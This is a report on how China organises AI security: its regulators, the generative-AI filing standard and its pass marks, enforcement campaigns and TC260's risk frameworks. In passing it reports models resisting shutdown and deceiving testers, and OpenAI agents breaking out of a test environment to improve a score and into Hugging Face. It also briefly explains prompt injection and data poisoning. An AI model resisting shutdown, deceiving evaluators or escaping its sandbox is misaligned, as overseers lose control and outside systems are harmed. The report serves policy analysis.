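# How China Organises AI Security: Official Platforms, Representative Cases and Safety Programmes

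## What "AI security" means in China and who is responsible for it

Chinese authorities use the term AI security (人工智能安全, *rengong zhineng anquan*) for their work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. It covers break-ins at companies that run AI models, chatbot answers that breach political rules, online fraud and, more recently, the possibility that an advanced system acts beyond human control. No single agency handles all of this. China also had no dedicated national AI law as of November 2026, Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), although a planning official had just promised to speed up work on one.

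In China, ministries, standards committees, state research institutes and companies divide responsibility for AI security. Regulators register public AI services and punish violations. Technical bodies write standards and issue warnings, ministries publish examples for others to copy, and companies sign pledges. How much a reader can learn from this work about an AI system's safety depends partly on what the organisers meant by "security" and partly on whether they could force companies to act.

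### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". A translators' note in the English edition of the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a central government policy, defines safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. The translators choose between the two words case by case. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both together, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

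A hacked model is the case closest to what "security" means in English. Companies use a program called Ollama to run AI models, including those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on their own machines. By default, it opens a network port without checking who is connecting. An outsider who finds the port can extract sensitive data, feed in false information or take the service offline, as the research institute CAICT explained in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

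A politically forbidden answer also counts as a failure of *anquan*. In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and only described the government's care for all ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but added similar statements. A set of sample test questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the official standard, lists efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under "undermining national unity", so by that measure an evasive answer is safe.

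The word *anquan* also covers fraud. CAICT counts AI-generated falsehoods that deceive individuals among the security problems of AI. In November 2026, Huawei, Tencent and other organisations published a voluntary pact on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. They promised to resist the use of agents in illegal online trades such as fraud, as Lianhe Zaobao reported in *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The term also covers AI systems that resist control. CAICT cites experiments by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests.

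Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, covered much of this range in an article in September 2026. As China Daily reported in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he listed political rumours from automated accounts, AI-written malicious software, foreign intelligence agencies that harvest data with web crawlers, Chinese users who process sensitive information with foreign AI products, and algorithms that help determine the accuracy of military strikes. He called for a coordinated approach to AI security, with a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning.

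Observers disagree about how far the meaning of *anquan* has shifted from its political core. Colville (2025) warned against assuming that Chinese companies pledging "AI safety" mean what a Western researcher would mean. His main evidence was a standard from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, that lists violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two impressions of that year's conference in Shanghai. Paul Triolo heard a marked change, with speakers now discussing loss of control and national-security risks, whereas *anquan* had more often meant public safety and social stability. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice it still meant security and information control, and he found loss of control largely absent from AI companies'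 priorities.

Both impressions can be accurate if the wider meaning is used in institutes and speeches but not yet in company practice. Official language has widened. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) quotes a May 2026 policy in which the CAC and two other bodies name "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. In September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over advanced models that break out of sandboxes (closed test environments) and attack real systems.

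### Three jobs under one name

Officials and companies use "AI security" for three different jobs, often in the same document.

Protecting AI systems from attack is the narrowest of them. Attackers can use methods that older software did not face. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In data poisoning, someone plants false or malicious material in a model's training data. CAICT treats accidental contamination as part of the same problem, citing research from Tsinghua University that put the pollution rate of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models at up to 46.6 per cent. Developers look for weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking a model themselves to find its failures before an adversary does.

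Using AI to defend networks is a separate matter, because the protected network may contain no AI. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify). The Standard reported that the company found the more tightly restricted American models less useful for this work. Chinese developers now cite such defensive uses as an argument for open-weight models.

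In its widest sense, AI security means preventing harm done by or with AI. Such harms include forbidden answers, fraud and loss of control, and CAICT adds emotional dependence on chatbots and recruitment software that discriminates by age. Under this definition, red-teaming shifts towards testing what a model will say. The CAC standard that Colville examined requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Because these questions check only the model's answers, a model could pass them all while running on a server with an open port.

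The State Council's Opinions contain all three senses. In a passage on governance, the council calls for AI as a defensive tool, to help with public-security early warning and "proactive situation assessment" in cyberspace. In one sentence of a later item, it asks for both the protection of algorithms, data and infrastructure and measures against bias and hallucination (plausible but false output). A reader who sees "AI security project" in a Chinese announcement therefore has to check what the project protects. A bank that installs an AI tool to detect intruders may well make its network safer without learning whether the tool itself would withstand a prompt injection.

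Chinese officials divide AI security differently. CAICT separates *neisheng* (内生) risks, which arise inside the technology, from *yansheng* (衍生) risks, which arise from its use, and Xi Jinping drew a similar distinction at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. CAICT places attacks in both categories, discussing the growing ease of attacking models under the first and the open Ollama port under the second. AI as a defensive tool does not fit naturally into either category.

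### Coordinating development and security

Official texts use the set phrase *tongchou fazhan yu anquan* (统筹发展与安全), "coordinating development and security". It commits officials to pursuing both at once but gives no rule for when they conflict.

The Opinions of August 2025, which launched the policy usually called "AI Plus", show how the pairing works. The State Council wants adoption of smart devices and agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Security appears among the general requirements, as "security and controllability", and again as the last of fourteen numbered items. In that item, the council calls for forward-looking risk assessment and systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response, but sets no figures or dates. It also asks for an "inclusive and prudent" approach with management by category and grade, which implies lighter oversight where the risk is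 lower.

The order of items in a list is weak evidence of officials' priorities. CAICT's researchers present security as a condition of growth, writing that the industry can develop sustainably only with a "security core" inside the "development flywheel". The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning body that coordinates AI Plus, also promoted both AI use and security at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Its official Wang Ruomeng announced more use of AI in mining, work at heights and emergency rescue, and promised to trace abuses such as deepfakes and crack down on crimes committed with AI, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警*. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese account of the event, reports that the planned legislation includes both transition periods and trial schemes for companies and a duty to disclose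 safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Shanghai report, considers the approach successful so far because rules in force from 2023 did not stop Chinese companies from producing models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3. The developers Graylin met there, however, found the rules burdensome. They followed them, but generally treated safety as a matter of compliance rather than research.

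The formula is harder to apply to open-weight models. The State Council promotes open-source AI in the Opinions, but in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed restricting exports of certain AI technologies. These include core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. A spokesperson justified the plan by "the safety and controllability" of the technology, as The Straits Times reported in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Officials use the same language to justify domestic content filters. The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports, so the ministry is evidently trying to support open source while controlling key technology.

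### Who can compel, who can advise and who can only publish

An organisation's legal form determines what it can do about AI security. A state body, such as a ministry, can issue orders, withhold approval and impose penalties. A state-affiliated institute does technical work for the state and may understand the technology better than the officials above it, but its findings are not binding until a state body adopts them. An industry alliance can ask its members to make commitments. A private firm controls its own products and can enforce contracts with its customers.

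| Body | Kind of organisation | Who controls it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | State body under Party leadership | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Compels: clears public generative AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | State body | State Council | Compels within industry and telecommunications |
| Ministry of Public Security | State body | State Council | Compels: enforces network security, investigates cybercrime |
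| Ministry of State Security | State body | State Council | Compels in espionage and state-security matters |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | State body | State Council | Coordinates ministries, steers investment, can intervene in sensitive cases |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Official standards committee | Works under CAC guidance | Advises through standards, which bind when a state body requires them |
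| CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team | State technical centre | Works under CAC guidance | Advises: issues warnings and helps to draft standards |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | State-affiliated institute | MIIT | Advises, tests and publishes |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | Industry alliance | Its members, with a secretariat at CAICT | Publishes tests and collects promises |
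| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Its management, with government support | Tests and publishes |
| Security vendors such as Qihoo 360 | Private firms | Their owners | Sell products and services |
| Concordia AI | Independent organisation | Its own management | Publishes and advises |

The CAC has the most direct control over AI companies, because a provider must complete a filing with it, including a security assessment, before offering a generative AI service to the public. Sources differ on who controls the CAC. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the American and Chinese bureaucracies, puts it under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body in which Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, holds a position. Colville puts it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. They probably differ because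 Zhuang Rongwen, head of the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of that department. Either way, the body that decides which chatbots reach the public has close ties to propaganda work, which helps explain why it gives content such high priority in its view of security.

The other state bodies deal with AI through their existing duties. MIIT handles industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Public Security polices company networks under the graded protection system, in which operators rank their networks by importance and protect them accordingly. The Ministry of State Security handles espionage and has considerable cyber expertise. The NDRC has gained influence through AI Plus, but the Asia Society describes it as mainly concerned with data centres and industrial policy, and its staff do not specialise in testing models. The Ministry of Commerce joined the bodies with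 power to compel companies on 16 October 2026. Companies must already register exports of the technologies on its draft list, even though the list is still open for comment, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The rules on agents show how a concern passes between different kinds of organisation. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their joint policy, which requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. In July the national standards administration approved a plan for a mandatory standard on agents that serve the public, as Yi reported in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). The CAC is in charge of the standard. The lead drafters are CNCERT, China Mobile (a state-owned telecommunications company) and an electronics standards institute. The finished standard is to serve as a legal basis for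 supervision, market entry and testing, so the drafters will write requirements that only the regulator can enforce.

In November twenty organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, followed with the voluntary pact. Its eight measures include monitoring agents continuously and automatically cutting off any that behave abnormally, as Cui reported in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). Neither CAICT nor the companies can fine a signatory that fails to carry them out. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told Cui that links between different companies' agents were still in technical trials, so the pact is partly preparation for later use.

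These organisations are less separate than their legal forms suggest. CAICT's governance report has four authors, whose affiliations are with CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI. CAICT, which MIIT backs, does much of the work on the AIIA's safety benchmarks and pledges. Companies also help to write the rules that bind them. Ten of the seventeen firms that signed the AIIA's safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the CAC standards that Colville criticised. An industry document may therefore be a good guide to official thinking, even though no company has to obey it.

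State-backed laboratories hold much of the expertise on frontier models, general-purpose models that are among the most capable. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains such models and runs OpenCompass, a large platform for comparing them. The laboratory also wrote a risk management framework for frontier AI with Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also evaluates models, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, studies which risks deserve testing. Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that does no testing of its own.

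The Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap", which it also finds in the United States, because the people who can evaluate advanced models have no power to give orders, while the officials with that power lack specialists. Graylin and colleagues are more favourable. They see a growing division of labour, with technical testing in Shanghai and work on risk and governance in Beijing, and note that Chinese leaders have spread responsibility in the same way in semiconductors and biotechnology. Both accounts agree that the technical evaluators lack clear authority, which is the most important point for safety. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand access to a company's unreleased model, or that its findings automatically affect the regulator's decision. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those it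 might judge.

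## What the law requires before and after an AI service is released

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public can carry out the security assessment for its CAC filing itself, and must keep checking the service for as long as it runs. How strict these checks are therefore depends largely on which questions the company has to ask the model and how many answers have to be acceptable.

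The filing duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets the numerical requirements. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its drafters, who include CNCERT, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, wrote it to support filing. A provider that ignored it would therefore need some other way to persuade the regulator. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), and questions in a note whether officials can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

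### Which services need a filing

The filing rules apply to services offered to the public that have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning they could influence what people think or bring them together to act. A general chatbot easily fits this description. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing and many others had not, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually goes through a lighter registration instead.

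The Interim Measures do not apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and the standard also defines a generative AI service as one for the public. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and use it in its own research for months before any of these duties applied.

The rules are harder to apply to published model weights. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through means such as a chat window or a programming interface, and a downloadable file of parameters is neither. Another company that runs those parameters as a public chatbot becomes a provider and takes on the duties. A developer can therefore probably release open weights without a filing if it offers no public service of its own. However, HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* reports that the CAC named poor safety management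 of open-source models as a target when it launched its 2026 enforcement campaign.

A company that supplies a model as a service has the duty even if the model runs on the user's own device. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services on phones had completed their filings, including those of Apple, Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi. The Beijing law firm Merits & Tree lists them in *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), a newsletter it produced partly with AI. Under the standard, an on-device service needs a filter on the phone that checks the model's answers, keeps safety logs and receives new keyword lists when the phone is online.

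### From training data to finished model

A company building a general chatbot in Chinese and English, for example, must check a random sample from each source, such as a website, before collecting material from it. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks, the company must not collect from that source. After collection, it checks the material again and applies the same limit. It then filters all the remaining material and tests the result, by hand and with software.

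The company also needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. It must record where it obtained its data and obey websites' instructions against automated collection. If it uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, but the drafters set no ratio. Data labellers must pass an assessment and may not review their own work.

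Next, the company tests the model's answers. It writes a bank of questions that covers all 31 risks and every language and type of output the chatbot supports. It also writes two smaller banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, by hand | None | 4,000 items of each data type | 96% acceptable |
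| Filtered training data, by software | None | 10% of each data type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

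The 5 per cent limit on sources and the 90 per cent mark for answers are in the main body of the standard. The other figures come from an annex of reference methods, so assessors have some room to work differently.

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's raw output, before any outer filter removes or replaces an answer. The company must also screen what users type, and for the assessment it needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates weekly. The finished chatbot may therefore give far fewer unacceptable answers than the raw model does in the test. If the developer also publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them gets the model without the outer filter.

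Some of the requirements are meant to protect the service from attacks. The company has to audit its code for vulnerabilities, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), monitor inputs for injection attacks, and keep its training systems separate from those that serve users. Assessors check this work mainly by reading plans and records. The standard sets minimum success rates for almost everything the model writes, but none for resisting attacks.

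### Political content in the tests

Eight of the 31 risks are classed as content that violates "core socialist values". They include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and separatism. The group also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information, which regulators in many countries try to limit. The remaining risks are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of personal rights such as defamation, and two kinds of poor answer (grossly inaccurate or useless) in sensitive services such as medicine.

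The minimums are higher for the first two groups, core socialist values and discrimination. The main question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of their 17 risks, but only 20 for each of the other 14. There must also be at least 200 keywords for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, while the other risks have no keyword minimum.

Colville, writing for the China Media Project, accepts that these tests protect users but objects that they put the regime's political security first. He cited a set of sample questions that is not part of the standard itself. In that set, advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power, the democratisation of Taiwan as harm to national unity, and academic research or public art as terrorism or extremism. When Colville asked Zhipu's model a question from the set about Taiwan's democratisation, it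 replied that no such process existed.

The standard's introduction gives a more general reason for it, which is that generative AI has brought many new cybersecurity risks and providers urgently need a safety baseline. The standard is also meant to stop models from avoiding difficult subjects. The questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, so a chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail.

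This does not resolve Colville's objection, because a reply that only repeats the official position presumably does not count as a refusal. The chatbots that named no Uyghur exchange programmes still gave an answer. Colville's evidence is weaker on how much political failures matter in practice. Under the standard, a separatist answer and a breach of copyright each count as one failure in the sample. CAC officials may be far less tolerant of separatist answers, but outsiders cannot check because the standard does not require anyone to publish the scores.

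### What a 90 per cent pass rate shows

Suppose human judges read 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and accept 900, so the chatbot passes this test. Another 1,000 questions would probably have produced a slightly different score. Statisticians express that uncertainty with a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a pass rate *p* of 0.9 and a sample size *n* of 1,000, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 0.0095. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pass rate, from about 88 to 92 per cent.

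A model just below the pass mark can pass by luck. If its true rate were 89 per cent, it would score 900 or more about one time in six. The standard does not limit how often a company may repeat the test.

A perfect score leaves less doubt, but it supports only the claim that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3 per cent. If the true failure rate were *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 answers would be (1 − *f*)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 0.003. If users asked a million questions of the same kind each day, a service with a perfect score could still give almost 3,000 unacceptable answers a day. A failure that occurred once in 10,000 questions would go unnoticed in about nine tests out of ten.

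How much this matters depends on the harm. A company can correct an occasional insult after a complaint, but even one answer that helps someone build a weapon may be unacceptable. The test counts each as one failure. A model can also pass the test while doing very badly on one risk. In a bank of the minimum size, a risk with 20 questions would supply only about 10 of the 1,000 in the sample, and a model that failed all of them would lose one percentage point.

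Because the questions probe the 31 risks, a score of 90 per cent does not mean that one in ten ordinary answers is unacceptable. But the questions are randomly sampled from the company's own bank. Attackers will ask other things, and a larger sample would not reveal a danger that no question in the bank covers. To find rare and severe failures, skilled testers have to search for them deliberately and change their approach after each refusal.

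### Labels, complaints and updates

Once the chatbot is public, the company must label the chatbot's output. The Next Web reported that AI-generated text, images, audio and video have needed both visible and technical labels since 1 September 2025. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must also declare it and use the platform's labelling function, according to Article 10 of the labelling measures, quoted in Merits & Tree's June 2026 newsletter. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

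Most published penalties for missing labels have been against people who post content. In February 2026 regulators announced action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). Two months later they punished three platforms for labelling failures, with measures that included regulatory inquiries, orders to correct the problem and warnings, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

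The company must also give people a way to complain, such as a telephone line or an online form, and set a deadline for handling complaints. Under the official Chinese text of the standard, assessors check that the channel works and that the company meets its own deadline. The company also needs monitoring staff to analyse complaints from outside and improve the service. People can also complain to the regulator, which opened a special section for reports of AI abuse during its 2026 campaign, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* (2026).

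If the company trains on what users type into the chatbot, it must let them opt out, for example through a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. It must also warn users that it will suspend anyone who repeatedly enters forbidden content.

After an "important" update, the company has to organise another safety assessment. The drafters did not define "important", so a developer that changes its model every few weeks has considerable freedom to decide when a new assessment is needed.

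### Extra rules for AI companions and banks

A sample of separate questions is a poor way to find harms that develop over a long relationship. Rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a personality and keep people company. The CAC issued them with the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. According to Merits & Tree's summary, a provider may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine, or design a product to replace real relationships, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It may not use a person's illness or age to push them into unreasonable spending. It also cannot reduce its liability by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour".

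These rules cover product design, which the national standard hardly addresses. They will be harder to test, because an assessor can count refusals but has no equally simple way to decide whether a friendly character offers comfort or encourages dependence.

A sector regulator can cover internal systems that need no filing, as in banking. On 18 June 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued 32 points of guidance on AI for banks and insurers, which Merits & Tree describes in its June issue. Financial institutions are to include AI in their general risk management, grade their uses of it by risk and control which high-risk uses may go ahead. A person must be able to supervise and intervene at key points in those high-risk uses. The guidance also covers risks from outside suppliers. A bank that uses a model only to help its staff assess loans may therefore not need to file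 with the CAC, but may still have to explain the system to its financial supervisor.

### Inspection and penalties

The CAC enforces many of these duties through Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"), a series of campaigns against online abuses. Its 2025 AI campaign ran for three months from 30 April. Local regulators in Shanghai penalised three apps that had skipped the required procedure, and those in Zhejiang ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not undergone a security assessment.

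The 2026 campaign, launched on 30 April, was to last four months. In the first phase, officials focused on how companies run their services. HK01 lists seven targets for this phase, including missing filings, weak filters, unsafe training data, data poisoning and missing labels. In the second phase, officials focused on content, such as false news, impersonation, violent material and harm to children. They also targeted what Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) calls "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic and harmful values.

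| Reported result | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, or websites and apps | More than 3,500 | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | More than 960,000 | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised or closed | More than 3,700 | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |

The second-phase figures come from a CAC notice of 2 September, which Xinhua republished in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The CAC listed warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure for services that refused to correct problems. It also published examples of violations, most of them about account holders' posts.

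Between the first phases of the two campaigns, the number of products rose about fourfold and the number of accounts about sevenfold. This may reflect more violations, inspectors working harder or more people using AI. The totals do not show which, because the CAC did not report how many services it had inspected or how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing. They are good evidence that regulators can remove content and products on a large scale, but little evidence of whether the remaining services are safe.

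The CAC also reported improvements at the companies. According to etnet, MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models, and DeepSeek had added software to detect abnormal training data. The CAC gave no test results to support either claim.

Other institutions also give companies reasons to file. Huawei added a check for filings and labels to its app store during the campaign. In June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange published conditions for AI model companies that want to list on its STAR Market, a board for technology firms, without yet meeting the usual financial tests. Merits & Tree reported that these companies must already have completed any filing they need. An AI developer may worry more about losing its app-store listing or having its share sale delayed than about a fine.

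### What the law does not yet ask of frontier developers

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to include an article on AI. The article commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. Legislators also raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations of the law to 10 million yuan. The new article gives officials a firmer basis for supervising AI, but it does not specify which dangers developers must test for or when they must stop a release.

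GB/T 45654-2025 sets the same pass marks for a simple customer-service bot and the most capable model in the country. None of its 31 risks specifically covers help with biological weapons, cyberattack capabilities or loss of control, although an assessor could place some dangerous answers under national security or "other content prohibited by laws". An agent that gave acceptable answers while taking harmful actions on a computer could also pass the tests. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is advisory, addresses some of these dangers.

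The standard also does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, although evaluators may use it. By contrast, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual third-party audits of large developers. Nor does the standard require developers to give the Chinese state access to a frontier model before they finish training it or start using it internally. The main legal duties therefore begin late for a company whose most dangerous model has not yet reached the public.

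Merits & Tree reported that TC260 started work on two more recommended standards in June 2026. One is for assessing a developer's safety capability at every stage from data collection to operation, and the other is for AI services that write code. Either could bring assessments closer to covering the risks of advanced models. This is especially true of the second, because a model that writes good software can also write malicious software.

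The AI law has moved slowly. On 31 July 2026, a day after a Politburo meeting called for a better system of AI governance, the NDRC promised to speed up the legislation, according to Merits & Tree. It was still promising this in November. The planned duty to disclose incidents and vulnerabilities would be a substantial change, because it would give regulators information about failures in real use that no company could have found with its own 2,000 test questions. Meanwhile, cities have begun drafting their own legislation. Hangzhou published a draft in July that combines support for the AI industry with local systems for assessing risks and responding to emergencies, and Xiamen's draft includes a chapter on safety governance.

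## Which dangers the official risk frameworks name

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework includes dangers that the filing tests largely leave out, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The committee has published a new edition every September since 2024.

A risk framework lists what could go wrong and advises on how to prevent it. A company that ignored the framework would break no law. Laws, by contrast, create duties that the state can enforce, and technical standards such as GB/T 45654-2025 set criteria that an assessor can check, such as a 90 per cent pass mark. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the 2024 edition to a "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules.

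The advice can still become binding later. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, describes how national standards usually draw on the framework, industry rules draw on those standards, and companies then grade their own systems by the rules. A developer can therefore use the framework as an early guide to what regulators may demand.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

TC260 presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) as a way to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Geopolitechs calls that edition a declaration and its 2025 successor an instruction manual. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition came out on 14 September, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The CAC guided all three editions.

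| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | TC260 | CNCERT | TC260, working with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre and others |
| Main addition | Principles and a first classification of risks | Principles for grading risks, and measures for each stage of a system's life | Separate sections on agents and robots, and five risk grades |
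| Loss of control | A future AI might gain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | A sudden leap in intelligence might lead to this, so developers should guard against it | Models already resist shutdown and deceive testers, and AI has begun to speed up its own improvement |
| Advice | General advice for developers, providers and users | More than 30 measures, arranged by stage | Guidelines for four stages, and an annex on managing agents |

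The advice to developers has become much more specific. The 2025 framework recommends that developers be able to restore an earlier version of a model, and that companies check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and keep logs once a system is running. It also includes kill switches among its technical measures.

In 2026 the drafters added an annex on agents, which OhmyNews compares to personnel management. Under the annex, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running.

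TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also calls for organisations to grade risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, and to match their precautions to the grade. A frontier model used only in its developer's laboratory would rank high for intelligence but low for scale. Its precautions would therefore depend on how the grading combines these factors, which matters because the filing rules do not cover such internal systems.

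### Inherent, application and derived risks

The 2026 edition divides dangers into three classes. Inherent risks (*neisheng*, 内生) arise from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing equipment and the operating environment. Application risks arise when people misuse a system or when it fails in use. Derived risks (*yansheng*, 衍生), which the English edition also calls secondary, are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. They include the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether.

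CAICT uses only two classes, so its "derived" risks include much of what TC260 calls application risks. The same failure can therefore have a different label in different official documents. Three cases show how this works:

- **An open port on a company's AI server.** CAICT discusses the Ollama port as a derived risk. Under TC260's scheme it would be inherent, because that class includes badly configured software for running models.
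- **A criminal who tells a model in plain language to attack a network.** TC260 treats this as an application risk. Under CAICT's two-part division it would be derived, because the harm comes from how someone uses the model.
- **The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.** This case fits two of TC260's classes. Under inherent risks, the drafters describe a model that broke out of its test environment to improve its score and entered a real system outside. Under application risks, they warn of agents that launch cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

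The class of a danger suggests who should act. If a model deceives its testers, its developer has to change the model or its training, while a company that gives an agent too many permissions can withdraw them. Both kinds of fix are needed in the Hugging Face case, because a safer model and a stronger test environment would each have reduced the danger.

TC260's "inherent" risks also include the political danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips, software and tools. No change to a model's training would remove this danger. OhmyNews considers this the most notable clause in the document. Its commentary also notes that the Chinese list includes ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity, and contrasts these with the American focus on how powerful a model is.

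Accounts differ on when the three classes appeared. Geopolitechs finds all of them in the 2024 edition. OhmyNews reports that Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law who explained the drafting of the latest edition, says the derived class was added in 2025. The difference is more about headings than content, since in 2024 the drafters had already described an AI that competes with humans for control.

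### Open weights, cyberattacks and biology

According to Geopolitechs, the spread of small open-source models was one of the developments that led TC260 to revise the framework in 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies growing concern about the abuse of such models as one of the main changes in that edition.

A year later, the drafters criticised both open and closed models. Anyone who downloads an open model may be able to remove or weaken its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Outsiders cannot easily audit a closed model's safeguards, and users cannot adjust them. Both criticisms are fair, and together they suit a government that wants to promote open-source AI. But a developer cannot use them to decide when a model has become too dangerous to publish.

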